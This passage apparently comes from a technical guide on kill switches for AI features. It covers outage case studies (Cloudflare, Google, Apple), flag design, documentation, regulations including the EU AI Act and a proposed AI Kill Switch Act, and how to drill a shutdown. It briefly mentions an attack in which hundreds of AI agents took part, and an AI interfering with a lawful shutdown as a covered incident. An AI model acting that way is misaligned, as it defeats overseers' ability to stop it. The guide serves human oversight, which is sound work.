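| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic (the post's opening says 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automatic test detects the problem |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | The good file is in place worldwide, and most traffic flows again |
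| 17:06 | All services work normally |

By this timeline, the main impact lasted just over three hours. Cloudflare later put it at about two hours and ten minutes but did not say which start and end times it used.

Cloudflare's engineers spent most of the time looking in the wrong place. For a while the system alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. This looked like an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time.

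Meanwhile, most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they control their Cloudflare settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Cloudflare says that its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and that some internal systems were unavailable because they depended on what had broken. It promised to review its "break glass" procedures, which give certain people extra access in an emergency. Google had a similar but smaller problem in June, when the outage also took down its status page and delayed its first public report by about an hour.

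The help-desk company would repeat this mistake if it built the kill switch page into the help-desk software. A better second path is a short command that changes the flag store directly, or the payment company's own website, where the engineer can revoke the refund credential. She needs a login for it that doesn't pass through the help desk, and instructions she can read when the company's network is down.

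Prince's list of remedies includes "enabling more global kill switches for features". A switch for bot detection could have shortened the 53 minutes between identifying the file and restoring traffic, but not the two hours before that, unless the engineers had been willing to turn off one feature after another to see what helped. Engineers can use a kill switch without knowing the cause of a failure, but they still have to know which feature to stop. That is easy when the payment log shows the assistant's name on every refund, and much harder when a whole network returns errors.

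Casalboni says that neither this outage nor Google's was an AI failure, which is fair to the extent that the bot model made no bad judgement. But the file was the model's input, and a company that thinks of AI failures only as bad answers might not build a switch for a bad input file.

### What to assume when the flag service is silent

Sooner or later, a running copy of the assistant will fail to retrieve the current value of the switch. The programmer has to decide beforehand whether the copy should then run (fail-on), stop (fail-off), or keep using the last value it received.

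Keeping the last value is usually best for a short interruption, since nothing changes for users. But a server that has just restarted may have no last value. Suppose the engineer turns the assistant off at midnight, the flag service fails at one, and a server restarts at two. If the program's built-in default is "on", that server starts paying refunds again, and nobody can use the switch to stop it. The built-in default for the refund tool should therefore be "off".

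With fail-off, an outage of the flag service also becomes an outage of the feature. If there is a decent fallback, that may mean staff type their own replies for a few hours. The company could also set a different time limit for each part, so that drafts keep using the last value for an hour before stopping, while the refund tool stops after two minutes without contact with the flag service. Limits like these also stop the feature on servers that have lost their connection and would otherwise keep running it after the engineer had used the switch.

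For the assistant, fail-off means that the product carries on without the broken part. Google and Cloudflare have the same aim, although their choices at first seem opposite. Google promised that Service Control would "fail open", meaning that requests go through when a check cannot run. Cloudflare says that its network should have let traffic pass when the bot module failed.

The designers of a feature that produces scores must also decide what value other programs receive while it is off. On the older version of Cloudflare's routing software, the faulty file caused no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero. Customers' rules treated a zero as a sign of a bot, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. Customers whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing. A fraud model that is off should return "no score" instead of zero, which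 may be mistaken for a real score. The code that reads the result should have a rule for handling "no score".

### Features that run on customers' devices

A company has the least control over a feature that runs on someone else's phone, as Apple's withdrawal of its AI news summaries in January 2025 shows. The feature condensed several notifications into one sentence. One summary made it appear that BBC News had reported that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering a health-insurance executive, had shot himself. The error was public by 14 December 2024, when Willison (2024) wrote about it.

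Apple first responded formally on Monday 6 January 2025, promising to label the summaries more clearly (MacDailyNews, 2025). Ten days later, it disabled summaries for news in a test version of iOS 18.3 (MacRumors, *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*, 2025). Apple said they would be "temporarily unavailable" for news and entertainment apps (BBC, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*). The public release followed on 27 January, and its release notes confirm the withdrawal (reprinted in MacRumors, *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements*, 2025).

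The public fix came 44 days after the public error. Apple spent much of that time deciding, and no switch would have changed that. But the last 11 days, between the test version and the release, came after the decision. Even after the release on 27 January, the withdrawal reached a phone only when its owner installed the update.

The download was 1.8 GB, according to Notebookcheck, and included changes unrelated to the false headlines. According to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Features*, installing the fix also automatically turned on Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that includes the summaries, whereas earlier updates had left that choice to the owner.

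The Independent reported that the phones generated the summaries themselves, so Apple had no model gateway to block and no server capacity to reduce. But a remote flag can still turn off a feature that runs on a phone. The phone can periodically fetch a small settings file and check the maker's digital signature on it. The file can also carry an expiry date, so that the feature stops on an offline phone that hasn't fetched a new file within, say, a day. People on long trips without a connection would lose their summaries until they reconnect, but that seems acceptable for a feature that puts false headlines under a news organisation's name.

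The summaries for news and entertainment returned with iOS 26 (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*).

### How a clean-up can delete the only switch

A company can build all of this and still lose its off-switch in a routine cleanup, if its only switch is an old launch flag. Pan describes how this might happen to a document summariser. At the end of the quarter in which the team launched it, an automatic tool for finding expired flags proposes deleting its launch flag, and an engineer approves. Six weeks later, at two in the morning, the model supplier introduces a new version of the model, and the summariser starts inventing clauses in legal documents. The team no longer has a switch to stop it.

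This example is invented, but every step is ordinary. Most flag systems show all flags the same way, with a name, a percentage and a history of changes, so neither the clean-up tool nor the engineer who reviews its proposal can identify the flag that is also the emergency stop.

Pan's remedy is to create two flags from the start, one named for the rollout and one named for turning the feature off, so that the tool can delete the rollout flag and leave the other. Some teams mark kill switches as permanent, which exempts them from the clean-up, and others keep them in a separate store. The help-desk company should also name an owner for each switch and require that person's agreement before anyone removes it. No one should reuse an old flag for a new purpose. The trading firm Knight Capital did so in 2012, with disastrous results.

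These measures protect the flag but not the code that reads it. If a developer reorganises the assistant's code and changes the flag name that the program looks up, the old flag stays in the dashboard, correctly labelled and marked permanent, but no longer controls the assistant. That is worse than a deleted flag, because the engineer will spend the first minutes of the incident believing that she has turned the assistant off. An automatic test that sets the flag to "off" and fails if the program still calls the model would catch the mistake before the new version is released.

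## Documenting the switch and meeting the rules

The engineer who built the assistant's switch may be away when someone has to use it, and she may have left the company by the time an auditor asks about it. Her stand-in and the auditor both need a written record. It should fit on one page so that the stand-in can read it quickly, and its entries should be specific enough that a reader could tell if they were wrong.

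### A record for the support assistant

The record below covers the operator's switch. Its names, dates and figures are fictional, and it uses the off state defined by the eight-line table in the chapter on what "off" must mean.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Switch and owner | *assistant-stop*. Owner: lead engineer, support tools. Record last changed 21 September 2026 |
| Off state | The eight lines of the off-state table, version 3. Check this one first: starting two minutes after use, the payment account's log contains no new refund orders under the assistant's credential |
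| Scope | All 300 shops. Stops drafts, refunds and the assistant's background jobs. Does not stop the search box, the fraud check or the ticket summariser. For a single shop, use *assistant-stop-shop* |
| Steps | 1. In the flag console, set *assistant-stop* to "stopped". 2. On the payment company's website, revoke the credential *assistant-refunds*. 3. On the model supplier's website, revoke the key *assistant-live*. 4. After two minutes, open the log of outgoing requests. If it shows a new model call from the assistant, block the assistant at the gateway. If the flag console does not load, do steps 2 and 3 first, then run the command on the emergency card |
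| Who may use it | Any engineer on the on-call rota, alone, at any hour, without approval |
| Propagation time | Limit: 2 minutes. Last measured: 50 seconds from step 1 until the last server obeyed, and 75 seconds from step 2 until the payment account refused the credential |
| Fallback | Empty reply box, page of stock answers, refunds wait for staff. About 80 refunds pile up overnight, and the morning shift clears them |
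| Known gaps | Refunds that the payment company accepted before step 2 go through. Text the supplier already holds stays there. Old ticket summaries may repeat what a draft promised. Unknown: whether requests waiting in the supplier's own queue still run |
| Last test | 16 September 2026, 01:00, live system, software version 8.4. Seven lines held. One failed: the nightly index rebuild sent ticket text to the supplier at 01:20, because it ignored the flag and used the search box's key. Fix released 18 September, not yet tested |
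| Conditions for restoring service | The owner can name the cause and has removed it. Someone has listed the wrong refunds for repair. The owner and the head of payments both agree. Start with one shop, on new credentials |

The failed test is probably the most useful entry on the page. The company learned about the index rebuild in a drill rather than a real incident, and the on-call engineer can see from the entry that the repair is still unproven. A record that lists only successes could mean that the switch works well or that the tests were too easy.

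The shops should get a shorter version. The company can leave out credential names and exact steps, which would help an attacker, but it should include the off state, the propagation time, the known gaps and the last test, because a shop's lawyers need that information.

### Which entries a reader can check

An auditor with access to the company's systems can check about half of the page. She can compare the entry on who may use the switch with the permissions in the flag console. If the console requires a second person's approval and the entry doesn't mention it, the entry is wrong. She can also give the steps to an engineer who didn't write them and see whether he can complete them.

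The propagation times and the test result are the strongest entries on the page because they can be checked against outside records. Both refer to an event at a stated hour, and the payment company and the model supplier should have their own logs for that hour, which the help-desk company cannot edit. The software version also matters, because if the assistant is now on version 9.1, the September test was done on a version that is no longer in use.

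Other entries are claims that a reader can't fully check. The figure of 80 refunds is an estimate until the fallback has run for a whole night. The conditions for restoring service are a promise about how people will behave under pressure, which no inspection can confirm beforehand. The list of known gaps is even harder to verify, because a reader can confirm that a listed gap exists but not that the list is complete. A company that writes "none known" may have searched for a month or not at all.

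The off state is a definition, so it can't be true or false, but it decides what the other checks look for.

### Microsoft's rule and two voluntary standards

Microsoft's internal *Responsible AI Standard*, version 2 (Microsoft, 2022), applies to all of its AI systems and requires much of this record. Under requirement RS2.3, which covers unforeseen failures, a product team must describe its rollback plan and its "support for turning features off". For each, it must document how long the change may take to reach all endpoints, meaning every place where the system runs. It must also state how long each model takes to update and how customers and users will be told about changes.

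A neighbouring requirement, RS2.2, covers predictable failures. If the design can't prevent one, the team must build a fallback and document roughly how long it takes to switch to it. RS2.4 requires training for the people who will have to respond, including customer support.

Because RS2.3 covers "all endpoints", a team must report how long the slowest copy takes to switch off, not just how long most servers take. Apple's news summaries stayed on each phone until its owner installed an update, so the accurate entry for a feature like that would have been "no upper limit". A team that had to write that down before launch might well have decided to build a remote flag.

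But a team can supply the description and time that RS2.3 requires without ever using the switch. Perez's more basic objection is that the Standard presupposes an ability to turn features off but never requires anyone to build it. The Standard comes closest to requiring a stop in RS3.7, which applies when evidence shows that a system is unfit for an intended use. Discontinuing the system is only one option in that case, alongside closing the gap or no longer advertising that use.

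Microsoft has since replaced this version of the Standard. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new Standard has one chapter for AI that the company develops and, for the first time, one for other firms' AI applications that it deploys. The report also says the Standard aligns with the company's security practices, which include "reliable shutdown mechanisms". Microsoft (2026) listed AI shutdown mechanisms among six topics in a February post on those practices, and promised practical guidance on each in the coming months. Requiring a mechanism to be "reliable" is better than asking teams to "describe" it, but less useful to an auditor than the number of minutes that RS2.3 demanded.

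Two voluntary standards for any organisation also cover turning AI systems off. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets out how to manage AI within an organisation. Its guidance B.6.2.7 suggests a documented plan for handling failures that includes a rollback plan and support for turning features off. Perez classes this guidance as something to consider, because it does not require that a system can be stopped. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, goes further. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage or deactivate" a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use. These must be "in place and applied", with responsibilities assigned, which amounts to a working switch with an owner.

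### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a stop only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness. The support assistant probably isn't high-risk, but if the help-desk company added a feature that ranked applicants for jobs at the shops, that feature would be. The company would then be the provider, which supplies the system, and each shop would be a deployer.

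These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July has moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the deployer's staff use a "stop" button or similar procedure. Annex IV requires the provider to assess the necessary oversight measures in its technical documentation before it puts the system on the market. Under Article 13(3)(d), it must also explain those measures in the instructions for use, so the shop should be able to look up where the button is.

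Perez thinks both provisions have limited effect. They apply before deployment, and the only technical measure they mention is one that helps people interpret the system's output. Annex IV also requires dated and signed test reports. It does not list the stop among the things to test, though a careful provider would include a report on it. A national authority can have a system restricted or recalled if its technical documentation stays missing, which gives providers a strong reason to produce it.

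Under Article 26(5), the shop must suspend its use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority if it has reason to think that the ranking feature may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. To suspend use, the shop needs a customer's switch that does more than hide the feature.

Perez finds two weaknesses here. First, the shop decides for itself whether it has reason to suspend. Second, the Act sets out who must notify whom but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. The shop could untick a box, send the required notice and do nothing more.

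The duty can also fall on a company that is badly placed to carry it out. Under Article 25, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, usually becomes the provider. The original provider must cooperate with the new one and give it reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that the Act aims this help at certifying the system, not stopping it. A shop chain that resold the ranking feature under its own brand would therefore need to secure a working switch in its contract with the help-desk company.

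### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for an "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency may request one to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. The responsible minister may recommend that companies prepare for an emergency shutdown but cannot require it, so a company could be ordered to use a switch it had no obligation to build. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation. It mentions the emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into implementing it.

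Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, sets clearer requirements. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority, which can also require a suspension. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of stopping duties in any national law examined. During a transition period, the authority can also request the suspension of systems that were already running when the law took effect, even without an incident, if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm. But the companies' own duty to stop a system begins with the incident, so a company may first have to show that its switch works when a failure would do the most damage.

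### How Perez counted forty instruments

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found a binding stop requirement in seven. Three target a system in operation: the EU AI Act, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's AI law. The other four let someone suspend a service, stop the flow of illegal content, end a violation or withdraw a licence. These are Korea's newer AI law, two Chinese measures on generative and human-like AI services, and California's AI Transparency Act.

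Both numbers depend on how Perez counted. Perez included any provision that gives someone the power to order a stop, obliges someone to carry one out, or requires the capacity for one, but excluded measures against a single user, such as closing an account. This definition is broad enough to include the Californian law, though few engineers would call what it requires a kill switch. Under that law, a provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

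The survey's total of forty includes thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires the operator to end a conversation. Counting them as one entry would reduce the total to 28 and raise the share with a binding stop requirement from about a sixth to a quarter. The survey is also one scholar's reading, partly of unofficial translations, and Perez says it probably isn't exhaustive. But Perez reproduces in full the provisions of all seven entries with a binding stop requirement, so other lawyers can check the classification.

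The rest of the forty include the best-known promises about powerful models. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit the companies to delaying or withholding development or release under some conditions, but none covers stopping a model that customers already use. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 contains no stop provision.

### The "kill functionality" of trading firms

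Perez left out laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate older activities in which companies now use AI. That limit is sensible for a survey of AI law, but it excludes one of the clearest kill-switch duties in force. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 governs investment firms that trade by algorithm, whether or not the algorithm involves machine learning. Article 12 requires "kill functionality", which means a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues to which it is connected.

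The article is a good model for an off state. It defines "off" at the exchange, where an order takes effect, regardless of the state of the firm's own program. The duty covers only unexecuted orders, since completed trades cannot be recalled. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The help-desk company meets a similar need by giving the assistant its own refund credential.

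The same regulation requires the firm to assess its systems and write a validation report each year. As part of that assessment, Article 10 requires it to test that its trading systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand heavy load. The tests must include twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. This condition is useful because the systems may be overloaded when someone needs the switch. But the firm must run the tests without affecting live trading, so the rule does not require a live drill.

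A kill switch is easier to verify in trading than in most AI features. The exchange keeps its own list of open orders, so a firm can see within seconds whether the cancellation worked. A shop has no similar list to check whether a model is still reading its tickets.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create a federal duty to maintain a shutdown capability. The details here come from the sponsor's copy of 13 July, ten days before Congress recorded the bill's introduction as H.R. 9917.

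The bill covers a company that operates a covered AI system, or a system that incorporates one, and makes it available to others, for instance as a hosted service. The company, together with its affiliates, must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The help-desk company falls far below the revenue threshold, but its model supplier may meet it.

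A covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning that the model no longer produces output
- terminate users' access
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the technology down

According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would also have to be able to throttle their systems. But the bill only lists throttling among the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the detailed rules. The list also includes moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the technology, which is the closest the bill comes to a fallback.

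The text does not require a company to test any of the four capabilities in advance. The Secretary would have to publish standards for shutdown, but these would be voluntary. Verification would come only after an emergency. If the Secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, such as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people, the Secretary could order the company to use its switch. The company would then have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the government would check by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. These checks would provide better evidence than a signed statement.

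The penalties are up to $2 million for each day of a violation, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A switch that doesn't work might qualify. That would encourage companies to look for faults, since they could fix them without penalty, but it would also weaken the incentive to find them early, because the 30 days begin only at discovery.

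Outsiders would see little of the evidence, because the bill's exemption from freedom-of-information laws covers nonpublic information that companies submit. The exemption would protect details an attacker could use, but customers would have to rely on the government's word that the switch exists.

The bill is not law. According to Perez, by early October 2026 it was before the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection, with Representative Moran as its only cosponsor. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to state in advance the conditions under which they would do so. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

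For the help-desk company, such a law would matter mainly through its supplier. If the government ordered the supplier to stop a model, the assistant would fail in all three hundred shops at once, perhaps with little notice. This can already happen under other powers. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and one of them, Claude Fable 5, did not return worldwide until 1 July. The help-desk company's fallback therefore has to work for weeks as well as for one night. The plan in the specimen record leaves refunds for the morning shift but does not cover who would answer the extra tickets in the second week.

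### What developers publish about their agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what developers disclose when almost no rules require it. They documented thirty widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, as of 31 December 2025. For each agent, they tried to fill in 45 fields of information on subjects including emergency stops.

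They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were worst in safety and evaluation and in how agents interact with other systems. Among fields related to safety, 135 of 240 had no public information. Emergency stops belong to another category, autonomy and control, so a buyer may find a description of a stop option more easily than the results of a safety evaluation.

The description may not tell her much. Staufer and colleagues used public documents and correspondence with developers, and opened accounts or demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. An entry on emergency stops therefore shows what a developer has published about stopping the agent, without confirming that the agent stops. The filled fields average 14 words, about enough to say that a stop button exists and where to find it. The line about refund orders in the specimen record is longer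 than that.

The index uses "none" when the researchers confirmed an absence and "none found" when they found no public information. A developer with an excellent switch would still get "none found" if it had no public page about it. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the thirty sent substantive comments.

### Which rules ask for proof

These rules may produce only paperwork, because a company can describe a switch, assign an owner and file the document without finding out whether the switch works. The table compares what each rule requires with what it would take to show that the switch works.

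| Rule | Status | What the company must have or do | Must it test the stop before an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Standard v2, RS2.3 | Company rule, since replaced | Describe how to turn features off, and the time to reach all endpoints | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001, B.6.2.7 | Voluntary guidance | Consider including the subject in a failure plan | No |
| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | Voluntary | Mechanisms "in place and applied", with people responsible | Not expressly |
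| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, Annex IV | Binding, postponed to 2027 and 2028 | A stop procedure, instructions and technical documentation | Not expressly. The file must contain test reports, but the annex names none on the stop |
| Korea, informatization law | Binding | Obey an official request to shut down | No |
| Vietnam, AI law | Binding | Fix, suspend or recall after a serious incident | No |
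| EU trading regulation, Articles 9, 10 and 12 | Binding | Ability to cancel all unexecuted orders, and a yearly validation report | Yes, every year, without affecting live trading |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Four shutdown capabilities | No. The government verifies compliance after an emergency order |

The sceptic is mostly right about the rules written for AI. None of them expressly requires a company to use its switch and record the result. Requiring a company to describe its switch also does little if it doesn't have one. In Perez's study of incidents, when an agent lacked a stop that was possible, what was missing was usually technical.

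But documentation is more useful when it makes a claim that someone could check, such as "two minutes, across all endpoints", rather than "we maintain appropriate shutdown procedures". A single log can disprove the specific claim, and a customer who relied on it may have a legal case if it was false. Writing it can also expose faults, such as a shared key.

The trading regulation shows that lawmakers can ask for more. They could copy its yearly test into an AI rule and require the company to record the date, the software version and the result for each line of the off state. Some drills would do more harm than others. A drill on a reply-drafting tool would leave support staff typing their own replies for an hour, while a drill on a model that screens payments for fraud may let some fraud through. If a drill could hurt people, the rule would have to allow a test away from the live system,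 as the trading regulation does for every firm.

A shop's contract can require the help-desk company, before any law does, to use the switch on the live system every three months and to send the shop the "last test" entry within a week, including any line that failed.

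## Testing the switch

A live test every three months is of little use if it can hardly fail. Someone could set the flag to "stopped", see "stopped" on a dashboard, set the flag back and report success without checking whether the feature had stopped. In a useful test, the team first writes down what it expects to see and checks that its instruments could show the opposite.

### One drill from start to finish

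The specimen record lists a drill at 01:00 on 16 September 2026, in which seven of the eight lines of the off state held. The company and the drill are fictional, but a real drill could run the same way.

The team starts by writing down, for each line of the off state, which log to check, what it should show, and from what time. For example, the log of outgoing requests should show no new model calls from the assistant after 01:02. The team also agrees that the engineer will stop the test and turn the assistant back on if support staff can't send replies for five minutes. All this has to be on paper before the test, because afterwards it is easy to explain away a stray call at 01:03.

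The next step is a positive control, which checks that the measurement would detect the assistant if it were running. While the assistant is still on, an engineer enters a ticket in the company's test shop on the live system. The ticket contains an invented phrase, "violet parcel nineteen", and asks for a refund of one cent. The phrase should appear in the outgoing log, a draft should appear on the screen, and a one-cent order should reach the payment account. The engineer also starts the index rebuild by hand and looks for the phrase in its requests. If any of these signs is missing, a later lack of activity won't show that the assistant is off, because the log may not cover that route.

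In an emergency, the engineer would set the flag and revoke both credentials as fast as she could. In the drill she waits between steps, because each control can hide the failure of another. If she revoked the supplier's key in the first minute, the drafts would stop even if the flag had failed on half the servers.

| Time | Action | What the team observes |
|---|---|---|
| 00:30 | Positive control | The phrase, the draft and the one-cent order all appear |
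| 01:00:00 | Set the flag to "stopped" | The last model call starts at 01:00:50 |
| 01:06:00 | Revoke the refund credential | The payment account first refuses a trial order at 01:07:15 |
| 01:10 | Revoke the supplier's key | The supplier rejects a trial call |
| 01:20 | The nightly index rebuild starts on schedule | The phrase goes out to the supplier under the search box's key. This line fails |
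| 01:30 | A member of staff answers a ticket | The reply box is empty, the stock answers load, and the reply arrives |
| 02:00 | Restore the assistant, starting with the test shop | The phrase appears in the outgoing log again |
| 09:00 | Compare refunds with the payment company's own list | After 01:00:50, it shows only the team's trial orders |

The time to zero model calls is 50 seconds. The team has to measure it using the calls' start times, since a draft begun at 01:00:40 may not finish until a minute later. It also has to watch long enough to catch a server that ignored the flag. Suppose that at one in the morning the assistant makes 12 calls a minute, spread evenly over 20 servers. A single server that ignored the flag would average 0.6 calls a minute, and if calls arrive at random, it would make none in two minutes about 30% of the time. Watching for five minutes, when the team would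 expect three calls from that server, reduces the chance of seeing none to 5%. The team can check faster by sending a trial ticket to every server.

The refund credential needs trial orders for a different reason. Once the flag is off, the assistant orders no refunds, so the absence of refunds doesn't show whether the account would reject one. The engineer sends a one-cent refund order with the revoked credential every few seconds until the account rejects one.

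To test how the switch handles work under way, she starts a long draft just before 01:00, prepares one refund without sending it, and lets the payment company accept another. The team predicts that the program will discard the draft and block the first refund, and that the second will go through. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* warns that a quiet dashboard can make the problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The comparison at 09:00 checks for this.

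A ten-minute drill would have missed the one failure because the index rebuild starts at 01:20. A drill that counted only calls under the assistant's own key would have missed it too. The team found the fault because it searched for a phrase, regardless of who sent it. To test weekly jobs, the engineer can start them by hand while the assistant is off.

The test includes restoring the assistant. If the phrase did not return at 02:00, the log might have stopped working at 01:00, and the missing phrase would not show that the switch worked. The team also checks that shops that had opted out are still opted out, and that no held refund has been paid twice. It then files the predictions with the raw logs and the software version, and marks each prediction as held, failed or unknown.

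### From automated tests to a full drill

No company should begin with a live drill. Cheaper tests find most of the simple faults first, and they hurt nobody.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Limiting the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test of every new version | A renamed flag, or code that crashes when the feature is off | Shared keys, slow propagation, other teams' programs | No users are involved |
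| Staging (a private copy of the product) | Errors in the written steps, a broken fallback, a failed restore | Anything that exists only in the live system | Separate credentials, so that no real money moves |
| One region or customer | Real keys, the real supplier, how staff react | Effects that appear only when the feature is off everywhere | Few users and a short time |
| Full production drill | The slowest server, the pile-up of work, the rush when service returns | The conditions of a real incident | A quiet hour, a rule for giving up, a tested way back |

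An automated test can block a faulty version before release. Google's *Testing for Reliability* describes bugs caught this way as having a repair time of zero because they never reach production, although somebody still has to fix the code. But the test has to follow the same path as real use. Google's engineers learned this from a Google Calendar outage, according to *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues. The engineers had done plenty of testing, but it followed a different path from real use and did not help them judge how the change would behave.

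Staging is the place to rehearse undoing a shutdown. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company lost access to key systems. The engineers abandoned the test and tried to undo the change, but the undo procedure failed because nobody had tried it in a test environment. They restored access within an hour using another method, which they had tested. Google now requires thorough testing of the undo procedure before any test on that scale. For the help-desk company, this means practising the move to new refund credentials in staging before revoking the live ones.

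Meta's practice is a good guide to the two live stages. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of switches that had operated on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger for over three years. Operators use it to turn off less important features when the servers are close to overload. One example switch stops a model from ranking comments and shows them in chronological order instead. This makes it a kill switch for an AI feature, with a fallback, although its purpose is to save computing power.

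Meta's small tests cover between 0.01% and 2% of users and last from 15 minutes to 36 hours. In the regular tests of single products, the smallest group has the most severe cuts. Meta compares it with a group that keeps every feature, which serves as a positive control running at the same time as the test. The help-desk company can copy this method by setting the operator's flag on two of its twenty servers. Users may notice inconsistency, because one request may reach a server with the assistant and the next a server without it. Meta limits its server-based tests to between 5 and 15 minutes for this reason. Turning the assistant off for one shop would look similar but would test *assistant-stop-shop*, a different switch.

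Meta also tests each service on all of its users once a quarter. Users filed more problem reports than usual during a combined test of several products, and the time people spent in the app fell by 11% when Meta applied the most severe level to a whole product in a small trial. Meta accepts this disruption because an overload would be much worse. A company whose switch has never stopped anything serious may find the disruption harder to justify, but it can keep the test short.

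Timing involves a similar compromise. A drill at one in the morning disrupts the shops less but shows little about what would happen on a Monday in December, when refunds would pile up much faster. Meza and colleagues found that the same switches saved different amounts of computing power in an ordinary test and in one where Meta had also redirected traffic away from two data-centre regions. The help-desk company could start with drills at night and, after a few clean ones, try a fifteen-minute drill in the daytime.

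Agents that work together should all be running during the drill. Homeland Security Newswire argues that testing agents one at a time can miss what they accomplish as a group, citing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part.

Some companies rehearse emergencies by discussing or role-playing them. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI told Axios its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Meta role-plays emergencies with the staff who would respond. These exercises can show whether people know who may use the switch, but not whether it works.

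### Cloudflare's kill switch on 5 December 2025

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare broke part of its network by using a kill switch. Staff followed the written procedure and had used the switch successfully in earlier incidents. The company published its account, including the faulty code, the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare's firewall inspects requests to customers' websites and blocks malicious ones. That week, a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, had become public. To catch attacks that exploited it, Cloudflare began gradually increasing how much of each request the firewall examined, from 128 KB to up to 1 MB. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so the engineers turned it off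 with the kill switch.

The switch's new value went out at 08:47 UTC through a system that reaches every server within seconds. By 08:48, the affected websites were returning errors to almost every visitor. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was flowing again a minute later, after an outage of about 25 minutes. The outage affected customers who used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules and whose traffic went through FL1, an older version of its routing software. They accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic (ordinary web requests) that Cloudflare carries.

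Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block", "log" or "skip". The action "execute" runs another list of rules. The testing tool used an "execute" rule to run a list of test rules. The kill switch correctly skipped the "execute" rule, so the test rules did not run.

The error came one step later, when the software collected the results. If a rule's action was "execute", the code was written to open the rule's "execute" record and put the other list's results in it. But the software had skipped this rule, so the record didn't exist. When the software tried to open it, it stopped with an error and sent visitors an error page. The code checked only the rule's action, when it should have checked whether the rule had run.

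This mistake had gone unnoticed in the code for many years because nobody had ever used the kill switch on an "execute" rule. The newer version of the routing software, FL2, did not fail. Cloudflare had written it in Rust, a programming language with strict checks that prevent this type of error.

### Covering every kind of object

Cloudflare's earlier successes were good evidence that the kill switch worked, but only for the kinds of rule it had been used on. An automated test could have covered the other kinds by creating a rule for each possible action, turning it off with the kill switch, sending a request and checking that a normal reply came back. Checking the reply is essential, because a test that checked only whether the rule had stopped would have passed for the "execute" action too.

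Google once missed a fault in much the same way. According to its *Emergency Response*, engineers carefully tested a new feature on a small scale, but not with one rare configuration keyword. A later change that combined the keyword with the feature went out worldwide on a Friday and made nearly all of Google's externally facing systems crash repeatedly.

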